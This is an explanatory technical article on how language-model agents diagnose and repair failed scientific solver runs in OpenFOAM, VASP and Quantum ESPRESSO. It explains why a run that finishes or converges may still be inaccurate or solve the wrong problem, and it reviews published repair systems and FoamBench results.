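# Language-model agents that run scientific solvers: how they diagnose errors, repair runs and tune parameters, and where they fail

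## What does the agent do, and when has a run succeeded?

A solver is a program that computes an approximate solution to equations, such as those for the flow of air or for the electrons in a molecule. Solvers seldom work on the first try. An engineer writes the input files, runs the solver, reads the output, corrects a setting and runs it again. Language-model agents now do this work too. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools and uses the results to choose its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, provides the tools and memory and sets the limits and the rules for submitting work. The cycle is a closed loop when the agent runs the solver, reads the output, changes something and runs it again with no person in between.

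Such loops exist in fluid dynamics, finite elements, quantum chemistry, power grids and astrophysics. Fluid dynamics is a convenient first example because OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source package, keeps its settings in plain text files that a language model can read and edit.

### One ordinary case

Suppose a user asks for the flow inside a square box whose lid slides sideways. The OpenFOAM tutorial *Lid-driven cavity flow* sets up this problem with a box 0.1 m wide and a lid moving at 1 m/s, so an agent can start from a copy. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instruct their agent to search for the closest tutorial, copy it, make the smallest edits that the task requires and run the case. If the run fails, the agent looks for the first error in the log, corrects it and reruns from the appropriate stage, repeating this until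 the simulation reaches its set end time.

The input files describe the problem and the method. One file divides the box into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each 0.005 m wide, and the solver computes a pressure and a velocity for every cell. Two more files hold the starting values and the conditions at the walls. One line sets the viscosity to 0.01 m²/s. The Reynolds number, which measures how far inertia outweighs friction, is speed times length divided by viscosity, and here it is 10. A control file sets the end time to 0.5 s and specifies the time step, the interval by which the solver advances the flow.

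The grid limits the time step. The Courant number is the distance the fluid travels in one step divided by the width of a cell:

Co = (time step × speed) / cell width

For this solver, the Courant number has to stay below 1 everywhere, or the computation may lose accuracy or become unstable. The fluid moves fastest next to the lid, at nearly 1 m/s, so the time step can be at most 0.005 s.

Now the user wants a finer grid. The agent changes the grid from 20 by 20 to 40 by 40 cells, which halves the width of each cell. If it leaves the time step unchanged, the Courant number next to the lid rises towards 2. The solver prints the largest Courant number at every step, so the agent can find the cause in the log, cut the time step to 0.0025 s and run the case again. A repair round is one cycle of changing the case after a failure and rerunning it.

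The agent works from four kinds of evidence. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, by convention zero if no error occurred. The log is the text that the solver prints as it runs. The residual history, usually extracted from the log, tracks how well the current solution satisfies the equations. The output fields are the computed pressures and velocities, which the agent can learn from only by plotting them or calculating with them.

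Many failures leave an explicit message. According to *Solution and algorithm control*, a chapter of the OpenFOAM user guide, if a user picks an equation-solving method that does not suit the matrix, the program stops and prints the invalid choice and a list of valid ones. A missing setting also ends the run with a detailed message. Fixing such errors takes little knowledge of physics.

Other repairs need more checking because the agent can change almost anything. The grid, time step, tolerances, maximum number of iterations and relaxation factors are settings of the numerical method. Relaxation factors limit how much a variable may change from one iteration to the next. According to OpenFOAM's documentation, a factor as high as 0.9 can be stable in some cases, and values much below 0.2 slow the computation prohibitively. The viscosity, lid speed and wall conditions define the problem itself.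 The agent changes both kinds of setting by editing a text file, and either change can make an error message go away. A good change to the method brings the answer closer to the exact solution, but after a change to the problem, the solver is solving a different one.

### Four levels of success

"The run worked" can mean four different things.

| Level | Question | In the cavity case | Where to look |
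|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | Did the solver reach its end without an error? | The simulated time reaches 0.5 s | Exit code and end of the log |
| Converged | Did the iteration settle? | Residuals fall below the tolerance | Residuals in the log |
| Accurate | Is the answer close to the exact solution of the equations? | A finer grid and a shorter time step barely change the velocities | Several runs, or a known exact solution |
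| Right problem | Are these the equations and inputs that the question calls for? | The viscosity gives the Reynolds number the user asked for | The request, the input files and measurements |

A single log is enough to tell whether a run finished, and it gives good evidence of whether the run converged. It gives very little evidence of whether the result is accurate. At most it lists the inputs, which isn't enough to show that the run solved the right problem.

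### From finished to converged

Finishing a run is weak evidence that it succeeded. According to OpenFOAM's *Case termination*, a case runs by default until it reaches the end time in its control file, and the user has to add an option to stop it when residuals are small. A steady-flow calculation can therefore use up its iterations and end normally without having converged. Xiao and colleagues count a run as complete when it reaches the required end time, which is a fair test only of execution.

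The solver divides continuous space into cells, which turns the flow equations into a large set of algebraic equations linking each cell to its neighbours. It starts from a guess at the solution and improves it with each iteration. After each iteration, it substitutes the current solution into the equations and measures the difference between the left and right sides. That difference, scaled to remove the effect of problem size, is the residual.

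OpenFOAM ends this process when the residual falls below a tolerance, when it falls below a set fraction of its starting value, or when the number of iterations reaches a maximum. In the last case, the residual can still be large.

An agent that has to decide when to stop a solver needs either a strict rule or the judgement to accept a run that doesn't quite meet one. The OpenFOAM tutorial shows such a run in a log excerpt for the cavity at a Reynolds number of 100. At 1.63 s, the horizontal velocity has an initial residual of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is already below its tolerance, so the solver performs no iterations on it. The flow has practically stopped changing. The initial pressure residual at the same step is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The tutorial's rule requires this residual to be below the tolerance, typically 10⁻⁶, but the tutorial still treats the run as converged, and most engineers would agree.

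An agent can also make a run "converge" by loosening the convergence tolerance, which does not make the answer more accurate. Strong under-relaxation has a similar effect on any test that measures only the change between iterations, because it keeps that change small even when the solution is far from correct.

Some practitioners prefer to judge convergence by the quantity they care about. The High-Lift Prediction Workshop (HLPW), in which many groups compute the same aircraft flows, sets out its criteria in *ICC and GCC*. Participants average the lift, drag and pitching moment over the last 20%, 10% and 5% of the iterations. The averages should differ by less than 1%, and the remaining slope should be close to zero. The workshop monitors residuals but leaves them out of the criteria because a sufficient drop is hard to define and does not guarantee a solution close to the true one on that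 grid. Meeting the criteria means only that more iterations are unlikely to help.

### The same loop in quantum chemistry

In quantum chemistry, density functional theory obtains the energy of a molecule or solid from the density of its electrons, using self-consistent field (SCF) iteration. Iteration is needed because the electrons move in a potential that depends on their density, and the density depends on how they move. Yang (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and describes how to solve it. The program guesses a density, builds the potential from it, and solves the equations for the electrons in that potential to get a new density. If the new density differs from the old one by more than a set threshold, the program refines the density and repeats the calculation.

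Feeding the new density straight back in often makes the iteration unstable, so programs mix it with information from earlier rounds, much as a flow solver relaxes its variables. Another remedy is smearing, which lets electrons occupy orbitals fractionally, as they would above absolute zero. An agent can adjust both, but smearing needs more care because a high artificial temperature changes the computed energy.

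Failure to converge is common in self-consistent field calculations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *On the Convergence of the Self-Consistent Field Iteration*, proved that the iteration converges from any starting point if the energy gap between occupied and unoccupied states is large enough and a further smoothness condition holds. They add that real systems almost never meet these conditions. Theory can suggest which systems will be difficult, especially those with small gaps, but it seldom guarantees that a given calculation will converge. Often the only way to find out is to run it, which suits an agent working in a closed loop.

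### Why a small residual can hide a large error

The residual is available at every iteration, but the error (the distance from the exact solution) normally is not, because computing it would require the exact solution. The OpenFOAM documentation calls the residual "ostensibly a measure of the error in the solution", but a small residual does not guarantee a small error.

Write the algebraic equations as Ax = b, where A is the matrix of coefficients, b the known right-hand side and x the exact solution. The solver returns an approximation x̃ with residual r = b − Ax̃. The textbook chapter *Conditioning of linear systems* derives the link between the two in a few lines. Since b = Ax, the residual equals A(x − x̃), and so the error x − x̃ equals A⁻¹r. Its size is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖, where the double bars stand for the overall size of a vector or matrix. Also, ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖ ‖x‖. Together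 these give

‖x − x̃‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) × ‖r‖ / ‖b‖, with κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖.

The relative error is at most the condition number κ times the relative residual. With a condition number of 10⁶ and a relative residual of 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1, so the error could be as large as 100%.

An approximate solution can have a small residual and a large error even in a system of two equations. The system x = 1 and 10⁻⁶ · y = 0 has the exact solution x = 1, y = 0. The guess x = 1, y = 1 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by 10⁻⁶. Since the right-hand side has size 1, the relative residual is also 10⁻⁶, which is small enough to meet many tolerances. But y is off by 1 and the exact solution has size 1, so the relative error is 100%.

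Less contrived systems can also have a large error despite a small residual. The University of Colorado's *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system* uses five equations whose coefficients are simple fractions from 1/2 to 1/10, with a condition number of about 1.5 × 10⁶. The proposed solution misses each equation by only 0.00001, but its third entry is −12.4, while the exact value is 2.52. Over all five entries, the relative error is about 188%, with a relative residual of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

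The error is often far below this upper bound. Notes hosted by the University of Arkansas also derive a lower bound, the relative residual divided by the condition number. With a condition number of 10⁶ and a relative residual of 10⁻⁶, the relative error can therefore be anywhere from 10⁻¹² to 1. A stricter tolerance that reduces the relative residual to 10⁻⁹ lowers the upper bound to 0.1%, but rounding eventually stops this approach from working. In *Linear systems in matlab with zero residual*, Rump (2018) constructed systems for which the computed residual is exactly zero and the answer is still highly inaccurate, often with no warning from the software.

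The cavity log contains residuals but no condition number. To judge how far to trust a residual, an agent has to estimate the condition number separately or test the answer in another way.

### Error from the grid

Even an exact solution of the algebraic equations differs from the solution of the original equations, because the algebraic equations use cells and time steps in place of continuous space and time. A finer grid and shorter time steps reduce this difference, called the discretisation error, but more iterations do not. If the answer approaches a limit as the cells and time steps shrink, it shows grid convergence.

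*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, part of the NPARC Alliance's NASA-hosted guidance on checking flow simulations, works through an example that calculates the pressure recovery of a supersonic inlet, which is the share of the incoming pressure that the inlet preserves. On three grids, each twice as fine as the one before, the results are 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. All three runs had converged iteratively, so their logs would not have shown a problem.

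The first grid refinement changed the answer by 0.00676 and the second by 0.00196, which is 3.45 times smaller. Each refinement halves the cell width, so if the error shrinks as a power p of that width, then 2^p = 3.45 and p is about 1.79, a little under the theoretical 2 for this method. Extrapolating to zero cell width (Richardson extrapolation) gives 0.97050 + 0.00196 / (3.45 − 1) = 0.97130. The coarsest grid was about 1% off that estimate and the finest about 0.08%. The NPARC Alliance gives the result an error band of 0.103%, which includes a safety factor.

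Such a study takes computing time. In the cavity, halving the cell width means four times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so roughly eight times the work. A harness that limits an agent's time or budget therefore limits how much the agent can find out about accuracy.

In quantum chemistry, the set of basis functions serves the same purpose as the grid. The program builds each electron orbital as a sum of these standard functions. Yang notes that the most accurate energy would need infinitely many of them, so every real calculation uses a limited number. An SCF iteration can converge perfectly even when the set is too small. The remedy is to enlarge the set and see whether the energy changes.

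### The right problem

Suppose the user had asked for a Reynolds number of 100, which requires a viscosity of 0.001. An agent that copied the basic tutorial and left the viscosity unchanged would compute the flow at a Reynolds number of 10. The run would finish and converge, and refining the grid would bring the result closer to the exact solution for the wrong Reynolds number. The log sample above doesn't include the Reynolds number.

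Agents that write their own solver code face a similar danger. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) point out in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* that a program can run successfully and give plausible output while performing the wrong computation.

The equations may also describe nature poorly, even when everyone agrees on the inputs. Practical computations of turbulent flow rely on approximate turbulence models, and HLPW compared two of them on one test case. Selected solutions gave lift coefficients between 1.075 and 1.080 with one model and between 1.067 and 1.071 with the other. These ranges do not overlap, although the workshop expressed high confidence in the grid convergence of both. Refining the grid further cannot show which model is more accurate, but a wind-tunnel measurement might.

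Engineers call the two sides of this divide verification and validation. Verification, usually shortened to "solving the equations right", determines whether an implementation accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model and its solution. Validation, or "solving the right equations", determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* takes its definitions from a 1998 guide by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

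Verification covers both convergence and accuracy. Checking that a run solved the right problem involves both verification and validation. The choice of turbulence model is a matter for validation, but verification should catch a mistyped viscosity, since the NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment* counts input errors among the things that verification should find. The same page distinguishes verifying a code, which means looking for bugs, from verifying a calculation, which means estimating an error band for one result. An agent that runs OpenFOAM uses code that others have tested, so it mainly has to verify its calculation, while an agent that writes a solver from scratch has to verify both the code and the calculation.

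The NPARC Alliance lists the checks in order: iterative convergence, consistency (a duct should let out as much mass as it takes in), the grid, the time step, and comparison with highly accurate solutions. An agent can carry out all of these inside its loop with only computing time and, for the last, a suitable reference solution. Validation, however, needs measurements. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, it holds only for the range of applications that experimental data cover, so an agent working on a new design may be unable to validate its result inside the loop.

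## How does an agent read a failed run and repair it?

Programs could repair failed runs years before language models could. Materials scientists needed these programs because they compute the properties of many thousands of compounds, and some runs always fail. Materials Project's *Custodian*, the guide to a Python package for managing such runs, says that even a 1% error rate over hundreds of thousands of jobs leaves thousands of failures, too many to handle one by one. The package repairs them with fixed rules. Newer agents do similar work with a language model instead of fixed rules.

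### Rules written in advance

Custodian pairs each job with a list of error handlers. Each handler has one function that checks the output for a particular problem and another that changes the input to correct it. Custodian then restarts the job. It stops when the number of errors reaches a limit, which is 10 in the guide's example.

The package has many handlers for VASP, a program for density functional theory. One of them searches VASP's error output for the text "LRF_COMMUTATOR internal error". If it finds the text and the LPEAD setting is off, it turns LPEAD on and the job runs again. The reference page for the handlers, Materials Project's *custodian.vasp.handlers module*, warns that with LPEAD on, VASP evaluates derivatives numerically, which can slightly change the results.

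Some of Custodian's rules don't need an error message. For one common type of smearing, a handler reads the entropy term in the output and narrows the smearing if the term exceeds 1 meV per atom. Another looks for metals that were run with a smearing method meant for semiconductors and reruns them with suitable settings. In both cases, VASP might have finished normally but produced a doubtful energy. Custodian can also switch VASP to a different algorithm if the job appears frozen because the output file has not changed for six hours.

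Such rules take little compute and make the same repair every time. An expert can work out a repair's side effects once. Custodian records all its corrections in a file that people can inspect.

But a rule covers only the failures its author foresaw, and it needs upkeep. According to Materials Project's *Change Log*, the developers had to revise one rule in 2022 because VASP had a new wording for the same error. Some rules also did harm. VASP sometimes raises the number of electron bands so that the work divides evenly among the processors. One handler flagged this as an error but had no correction for it, so Custodian killed runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

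An error message can also be a late symptom of a different problem. In VASP, the POTIM setting scales how far atoms move at each step towards their equilibrium positions. If POTIM is too large, the geometry gets worse from step to step and the run typically crashes with some other error, such as "BRMIX: very serious problems". A rule that reacts only to the BRMIX text would treat the wrong problem. Custodian therefore has a separate handler that monitors the energy during the run for jumps of more than 1 eV.

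People who read logs by hand also have to check that the reported error is what makes the job fail. Anubhav gives a user this advice in a reply in *Errors with Vasp defect calculations*, a thread in the Materials Project's development group, and warns against expecting Custodian to solve every problem.

AiiDA, a workflow manager, uses similar handlers in its restart workflows. According to AiiDA-VASP's *Source code for aiida_vasp.workchains.vasp*, AiiDA calls the handlers in order of priority after a calculation fails. If none of them handles the failure, AiiDA launches the calculation again, but it stops after two unhandled failures in a row. A second launch can get past a random fault, such as a disk error, but it can't correct a wrong setting. Custodian corrects errors while a calculation is running, whereas AiiDA's workflows correct them between steps, according to the documentation of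 aiida-cusp, a plugin that connects the two.

A language model can respond to an error message that no rule covers, but nobody has checked its repair in advance.

### MetaOpenFOAM: writer, runner and reviewer

*MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early repair loop for OpenFOAM, built with GPT-4o. The system splits the work into four roles. An architect finds a similar tutorial and lists the files the case needs. A writer produces those files, a runner writes and executes the script that starts the solver, and a reviewer analyses any error. The cycle repeats until the errors stop or it reaches a limit, set at 20 rounds in the tests.

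The reviewer starts with the failed command, the error text and a list of the input files. It decides whether a file is missing or has the wrong contents, and which files the error involves. If a file is missing, the writer creates it. Otherwise the model receives the error and the contents of the related files, and must return a complete corrected file because the program saves the answer and runs it directly. This keeps the software simple, but the model may also alter lines that were correct.

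One test case simulates turbulence in a box with periodic sides, where fluid leaving through one face re-enters through the opposite face. The first run stopped with the message "No 'neighbourPatch' provided", meaning that a periodic face had no partner. The reviewer traced this to the file that defines the grid, and the writer corrected it. The next run stopped because the velocity file had no entry for the face "periodic_x_half0". The first repair probably caused this error, since it seems to have given the faces new names that the velocity file did not yet contain. The reviewer sent the velocity file back to the writer, and the third run finished.

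This design assumes that the error text is enough to identify the faulty file and that the reviewer has a suitable kind of repair available. Chen and colleagues tested the second assumption by removing the step that can add files to the case. When OpenFOAM then reported a missing file, the system kept editing existing files, and the turbulence case used all 20 rounds every time.

Repetition was a problem in the full system too. The reviewer prompts that Chen and colleagues published include the current error and files but no record of earlier attempts. They ran the model at a very low temperature, which makes its output less random, and in two cases it kept making the same mistakes. Raising the temperature can break such a cycle but can also disrupt a repair that was working. A moderate temperature cut the average number of rounds from 12.5 to 6.4 for a lid-driven cavity and from 16.3 to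 9.3 for a heated cavity, but raised it from 2.4 to 14.6 in the turbulence case.

### Foam-Agent: error records and small changes

Foam-Agent (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) also has a writer, a runner and a reviewer, but its runner first converts the logs into structured records of each error's message, location and severity. The reviewer then works from these records, the case files and a stored history of earlier attempts.

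Yue and colleagues describe the repair as an optimisation problem. If S is the set of case files and ΔS is a patch, meaning a set of changes to those files, round t produces

S(t) = S(t − 1) + ΔS(t),

where the plus sign means "apply the patch". The reviewer looks for the smallest patch that removes the current errors and respects the user's requirements. After each round, the system adds the old files, the errors and the patch to its history, to keep the reviewer from going round in circles.

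The model receives these aims as written instructions. One prompt includes an instruction to return only the files that need changing, though the model still has to write out each of them in full. Another contains the earlier errors and analyses, along with a request for a different approach. Nothing in the prompts measures the size of a patch, so the model may not produce the smallest one, even though that is the goal.

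The prompts also contain a rule much like Custodian's. OpenFOAM stops if any term in the equations lacks a numerical scheme. The missing term can have a name like "div(phi,(p|rho))", and a model might read the vertical bar as "or" and define something else. The reviewer is therefore instructed to define the keyword exactly as it appears in the log.

That rule removes the error message but doesn't specify which scheme to choose. OpenFOAM accepts any valid scheme, including one that smears out sharp features of the flow. The error records can show that an entry is missing, but choosing a good one takes knowledge of the problem or a similar tutorial. Foam-Agent also gives the reviewer such a tutorial.

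The reviewer may not change any parameter the user has specified or ask the user a question. These rules protect the problem from a careless repair, but they rely on the user's values being workable. Suppose the user who wants the finer cavity grid also fixes the time step at 0.005 s, which is too long for that grid. If the run becomes unstable, the proper repair is to shorten the time step, but the prompt forbids that. If the user has not given a viscosity, the agent could still raise it to stabilize the flow, which would change the problem.

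Foam-Agent also tries to prevent errors before the first run. It writes each file after the files it depends on, so the boundary conditions come after the physical properties they use. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, this ordering reduced the average number of reviews per case from 0.90 to 0.79 at temperature zero, and from 1.87 to 0.96 at a higher temperature.

### SwarmFoam: the first error first

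An OpenFOAM case runs several programs in sequence. If the program that builds the grid fails, later programs may fail too, because they have no grid to work on. A single mistake then puts several errors in the logs, and a reviewer that reads all of them may try to repair files that were fine.

*SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the first error as the cause of the failure. In each round, its reviewer explains only that error and gives a file path for it. Xiao and colleagues give their coding agent a similar instruction.

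The procedure combines fixed checks with a language model:

1. If the grid program has left no log, or the time format has caused a precision error, SwarmFoam uses a dedicated handler.
2. For any other failure, it deletes the files that the run produced, so that the case returns to its earlier state.
3. It takes the first error and asks the model to classify it as a missing file or a format error.
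4. It asks for a diagnosis suited to that class and passes the result to the writer, which creates or corrects the file.

In a simulation of a burning methane jet, for example, the first error came from a missing entry called "rhoFinal" in the solver settings file. The reviewer identified the entry and the file, and the writer added the entry in the next round.

Yang and colleagues compared SwarmFoam with Foam-Agent on ten cases, using the same language model for both. SwarmFoam used about 84% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), with no significant difference in the share of cases that passed. They credit the reduction to the first-error rule, which has the agent repair one file at a time, although the two systems differ in other ways. The rule can also increase the number of rounds, since independent mistakes come up one after another.

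The format-error class is much broader than the other. The prompt defines a format error as a file that breaks OpenFOAM's conventions, lacks a keyword or has an improper configuration. That covers both a forgotten bracket, which can be corrected by knowing the syntax, and a wrong boundary condition, which requires physics. When Yang and colleagues later sorted the errors into hand-picked categories, configuration errors were the largest group, at 44.9% of the errors in cases that users had described in words and 71.1% in cases that also included an image.

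The missing-file error class can also mislead. Models sometimes leave stray text at the top of a file, and OpenFOAM may then treat the file as empty, so the error looks like a missing file even though the file exists. SwarmFoam removes such text before saving a file, but some still gets through.

The first-error rule works well for set-up mistakes, where the first message usually appears close to the fault. It works less well when a solution grows unstable over many time steps. The first error may then be a failed arithmetic operation, while the useful evidence is the rising Courant number earlier in the log, which the solver doesn't print as an error. SwarmFoam labels failures that are neither missing files nor format problems "unknown type", which gives the writer little to work with.

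### DREAMS: a separate helper for convergence

A self-consistent field calculation that fails to converge is harder to diagnose than a missing file or keyword, which an agent can identify by name. This is because the calculation may just reach its maximum number of iterations, and many different settings could be responsible.

*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate language model to suggest fixes for calculations that fail to converge. The system carries out density functional theory studies of crystals and surfaces with the program Quantum ESPRESSO. A supervisor plans the study, one agent sets up and analyses the calculations, and another runs them on a computing cluster. If a job fails to converge, the set-up agent calls a tool with the job's name. The tool finds the job's files and sends the contents of each to the separate model, with a short request for suggested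 fixes. The set-up agent uses the answer to write a new input file, and the calculation starts again from the beginning.

The helper has a separate context, so it reads the job's files without the long history of the study. Wang and colleagues saw the set-up agent make erratic repairs and invent things when it read such files itself. They saw less of this with the helper, but they did not systematically measure how often its suggestions fix a failed job.

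DREAMS differs most from Custodian in where the remedies come from. Neither the helper's prompt nor the tool contains a list of remedies, a decision tree or a lookup table. The suggestions come from what the model learned in training, applied to the files in front of it. Wang and colleagues give these examples:

| Setting | Suggestion | Helper's reason | Does it change the converged energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
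| Energy cutoff, which limits the size of the basis set | Raise it to 80 Ry | Transition metals need a higher cutoff with this type of pseudopotential | Yes |
| Smearing width | Raise it to 0.03 Ry | This helps with metals | Yes |
| Mixing factor, the weight of the new density in each update | Lower it from 0.7 to 0.3 | Charge is sloshing back and forth | Normally no |
| Mixing method | Switch from plain mixing to "local-TF" | A more sophisticated method can help in difficult cases | Normally no |
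| Maximum number of iterations | Raise it from 200 to 300 | The calculation was still making progress | Normally no |

A pseudopotential is a simplified description of an atom's nucleus and inner electrons. Wang and colleagues judge the suggestions consistent with expert practice and the program's manual. An experienced user would probably try several of them. But the agent can't always accept a suggestion that changes the converged energy, even if it would make the calculation converge.

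The study of carbon monoxide on platinum shows the reason most clearly. The goal was to find the energy difference between two places where the molecule can sit on the surface. Errors cancel in such a difference only if all the calculations use the same physical settings. When some calculations failed to converge, the agents changed the mixing and other iteration controls, but rejected changes to the smearing and to the k-point spacing, which sets how densely the program samples the crystal's electron states.

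A checking model still issued a warning because the repaired runs used different iteration controls from the runs on the bare surface. The supervisor overruled the warning on the grounds that these controls affect whether a calculation converges but do not change the converged energy. That is usually right, although a self-consistent calculation can sometimes converge to more than one state.

DREAMS as a whole closely reproduced expert results. For 27 elemental crystals, its average error in atomic spacing was between 0.36% and 1.00%, depending on the crystal structure. For carbon monoxide on platinum, it obtained an energy difference of 0.1078 eV with one standard approximation, and a human expert obtained 0.108 eV.

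These numbers are only weak evidence of how well the helper works. When Wang and colleagues ran DREAMS without its system of checks, the result for platinum was still within 0.2% of the expert's, even though only 81% of the essential steps succeeded, compared with all of them when the checks were on. Some calculations in the tests of slab thickness and vacuum spacing had not converged, and the agent had simply picked settings that seemed reasonable. The errors then partly cancelled in the final subtraction.

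### Re4: consultant, programmer and reviewer

An agent that writes its own solver has more places to look for a fault, because the mistake can be in the mathematics or the code as well as in the settings. Cheng, Zhang and He (2025), in *Re4*, divide this work among three roles:

- The consultant receives the problem, explains its mathematical difficulties and proposes several ways to solve it.
- The programmer chooses a method and writes a Python program along with a short technical description. A separate tool runs the program and collects its output, warnings and errors.
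- The reviewer reads the problem, the consultant's explanation, the code, the description and the results. It accepts the program or asks for a revision, and it labels each comment as a matter of runtime, structure or accuracy and as major or minor.

The programmer then revises the code and the tool runs it again. In normal use the loop ends when the reviewer accepts the program or the system reaches a limit, but Cheng and colleagues always ran two revisions in their tests to compare the stages. When the task was to solve a differential equation, they kept the reference solution out of the loop, so the reviewer had to judge accuracy without it.

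In one of these tasks, GPT-5-mini, a model from 2025, wrote a solver for the flow past a cylinder. One attempt crashed before the first time step because the array of horizontal velocities measured 221 by 120, while the mask that marks the cylinder measured 120 by 221. Swapping the mask's dimensions would have removed the error message. But the program was also inconsistent in how it converted two-dimensional arrays into the vectors that the linear solver needs, and that fault would have remained. The review covered both problems, and the revised programs corrected them.

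If an agent makes only the smallest change that removes an error message, the underlying mistake can remain, and the program may then run but give a wrong answer.

The reviewer's wider view also helps with programs that don't crash. For an unsteady flow in a channel, DeepSeek-R1 first wrote code that calculated the slopes at each edge using values from the opposite edge, as if the channel wrapped around. This was valid code, so it raised no error. Later revisions used one-sided differences at the edges, which removed the false connection.

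Cheng and colleagues note that if the consultant proposes a flawed strategy, the reviewer may struggle to redirect the programmer. They plan to let the system return to the consultant when failures persist. The reviewer is also not fully independent of the consultant, because the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, proposed the methods and judged the results, though in separate contexts.

### The error text is the main evidence

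All of these designs rely mainly on the text a failed run produces. The OpenFOAM systems also use this text to determine when to start and stop repairs. Foam-Agent returns the case as soon as a run succeeds. MetaOpenFOAM can check automatically that a run has reached its end time, but it needs a person to judge whether the run meets the user's request. Yue et al. and Yang et al. both leave checking the results to future work.

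The helper in DREAMS and the reviewer in Re4 read more than error messages, but an error message still makes their search much shorter. Cheng and colleagues observed that a crash points to array shapes and indexing. When a program runs but gives an unphysical result, the search is wider and has to cover the boundary conditions, the links between the equations and the convergence.

Reviewing the error text raises the share of runs that finish in all three OpenFOAM systems, since many failures come from a missing file, an undefined keyword or a mismatch between two files, and the message appears close to the fault. An unstable run may crash long after the mistake that caused it, so the agent has to look further back than the message. If a run finishes cleanly with the wrong viscosity, the reviewer in these systems has no error to work from, and the loop ends.

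## How much does repair raise the success rate?

A repair loop gets more runs to finish, but some of those runs still give wrong answers, so the size of the gain depends on what counts as success. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured this gain on several sets of computer-aided engineering (CAE) simulations.

One study examined whether an agent still needs the separate writers, runners and reviewers of systems such as Foam-Agent. Its agents ran in general coding harnesses, which contain nothing specific to simulation. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four combinations of harness and model, and the study used it for the detailed tests.

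### What FoamBench measures

Most of the evidence comes from FoamBench, a set of OpenFOAM tasks by Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *CFDLLMBench*. They made ten variants of each of 11 official OpenFOAM tutorials by changing values such as the inlet velocity, the viscosity or a wall temperature. In each of these 110 cases, the agent receives a short description of the flow and must write all the input files and run the simulation. Another 16 cases, called FoamBench-Advanced, require larger changes, such as a new obstacle or a different turbulence model.

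A case passes if the run finishes and the final fields are close to those of a reference run. The measure of closeness is the normalised mean squared error,

NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²,

where yᵢ are the reference values and ŷᵢ are the agent's. The limit is 10%, which is more lenient than it sounds because the errors are squared. An NMSE of 10% means that the typical error is √0.1, or about 32%, of the typical size of the field. When Somasekharan and colleagues lowered the limit to 1%, which corresponds to a typical error of 10%, the success rate of their best system fell from 33.6% to 26.4%.

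### Success by number of calls

Shi and Zhang report how many of the 110 cases passed within a given number of calls. A call is one execution of an OpenFOAM program. Reading and editing files do not count as calls.

| Calls allowed | Cases passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 79 | 71.8% |
| 3 | 85 | 77.3% |
| 5 | 99 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 106 | 96.4% |

Repair explains almost none of the rise from 0.9% to 71.8%, because most cases need one call to build the grid and another to run the solver. An agent limited to a single call would fail these cases even if it made no mistakes.

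Shi and Zhang attribute the remaining rise, from 71.8% to 96.4% (27 cases), to repair. This is better read as an upper limit, because some cases need extra calls for set-up programs, as Shi and Zhang note when they explain the gain between three and five calls. In the ten shallow-water cases, for example, a program called setFields sets the depth of the water over a submerged bump before the solver starts, so even a faultless agent would normally need three calls per case. Isolating the effect of repair would require counting failed calls separately from planned ones.

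The table also leaves out some corrections. Edits don't count as calls, so the agent can find and fix a mistake before it first calls OpenFOAM. Some of the 79 cases that passed within two calls may therefore have had mistakes in their first drafts.

It is also unclear whether ten calls are enough. Raising the limit from five to ten calls added seven cases, one more than raising it from two to three, although Shi and Zhang describe the curve as levelling off. They list no higher limit, and their agents sometimes failed because they ran out of calls.

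### Tutorials and reflection

Shi and Zhang also varied the agent's access to tutorials. It passed 89 of the 110 cases (80.9%) with no tutorial, 102 (92.7%) with a list of tutorials it could open, and 106 (96.4%) when it had to read the relevant tutorial first. They conclude that engineers should focus on supplying domain knowledge, since a general harness already provides the repair loop.

The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On 45 tasks from SimBench, which uses the mechanics simulator PyChrono, required reading raised the number of passes from 22 to 25, and optional reading made no difference. On 12 finite-element tasks from MCP-SIM, the agent passed all 12 with or without tutorials.

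The gain on FoamBench is large partly because its cases are variants of the tutorials. An agent that reads the right tutorial only has to change a few values. This is realistic, since engineers also start from tutorials, but the 15.5-point gain may not carry over to a problem without a close tutorial.

The instructions that Shi and Zhang gave the agent also fit FoamBench closely. They told it to keep the special water depth over the bump even if the user asks for "uniform" initial conditions. They also told it to leave the grid alone unless the user explicitly asks for a change, and warned that a mismatched grid would make the case fail the evaluation. Both instructions raise the score when the reference solution comes from the tutorial, but a user who really wanted a uniform depth would get the solution to a different problem.

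Shi and Zhang also tested adding an instruction to reflect on the case files and solver script before running the solver. The agent again passed 106 cases. This is weak evidence against reflection in general, because the standard instructions already told the agent to compare the request with the tutorial using a checklist and to check that the files agreed with each other. The result does suggest that one more review of the same files, without new evidence, helps little.

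### How far to trust the 96.4%

Each of these figures comes from a single run. If the cases were independent, 106 passes out of 110 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 91% and 99%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because misunderstanding one tutorial can affect all ten of its variants. The four-case difference between optional and required reading could be due to chance, but the 17-case difference between no tutorial and required reading is hard to explain by chance.

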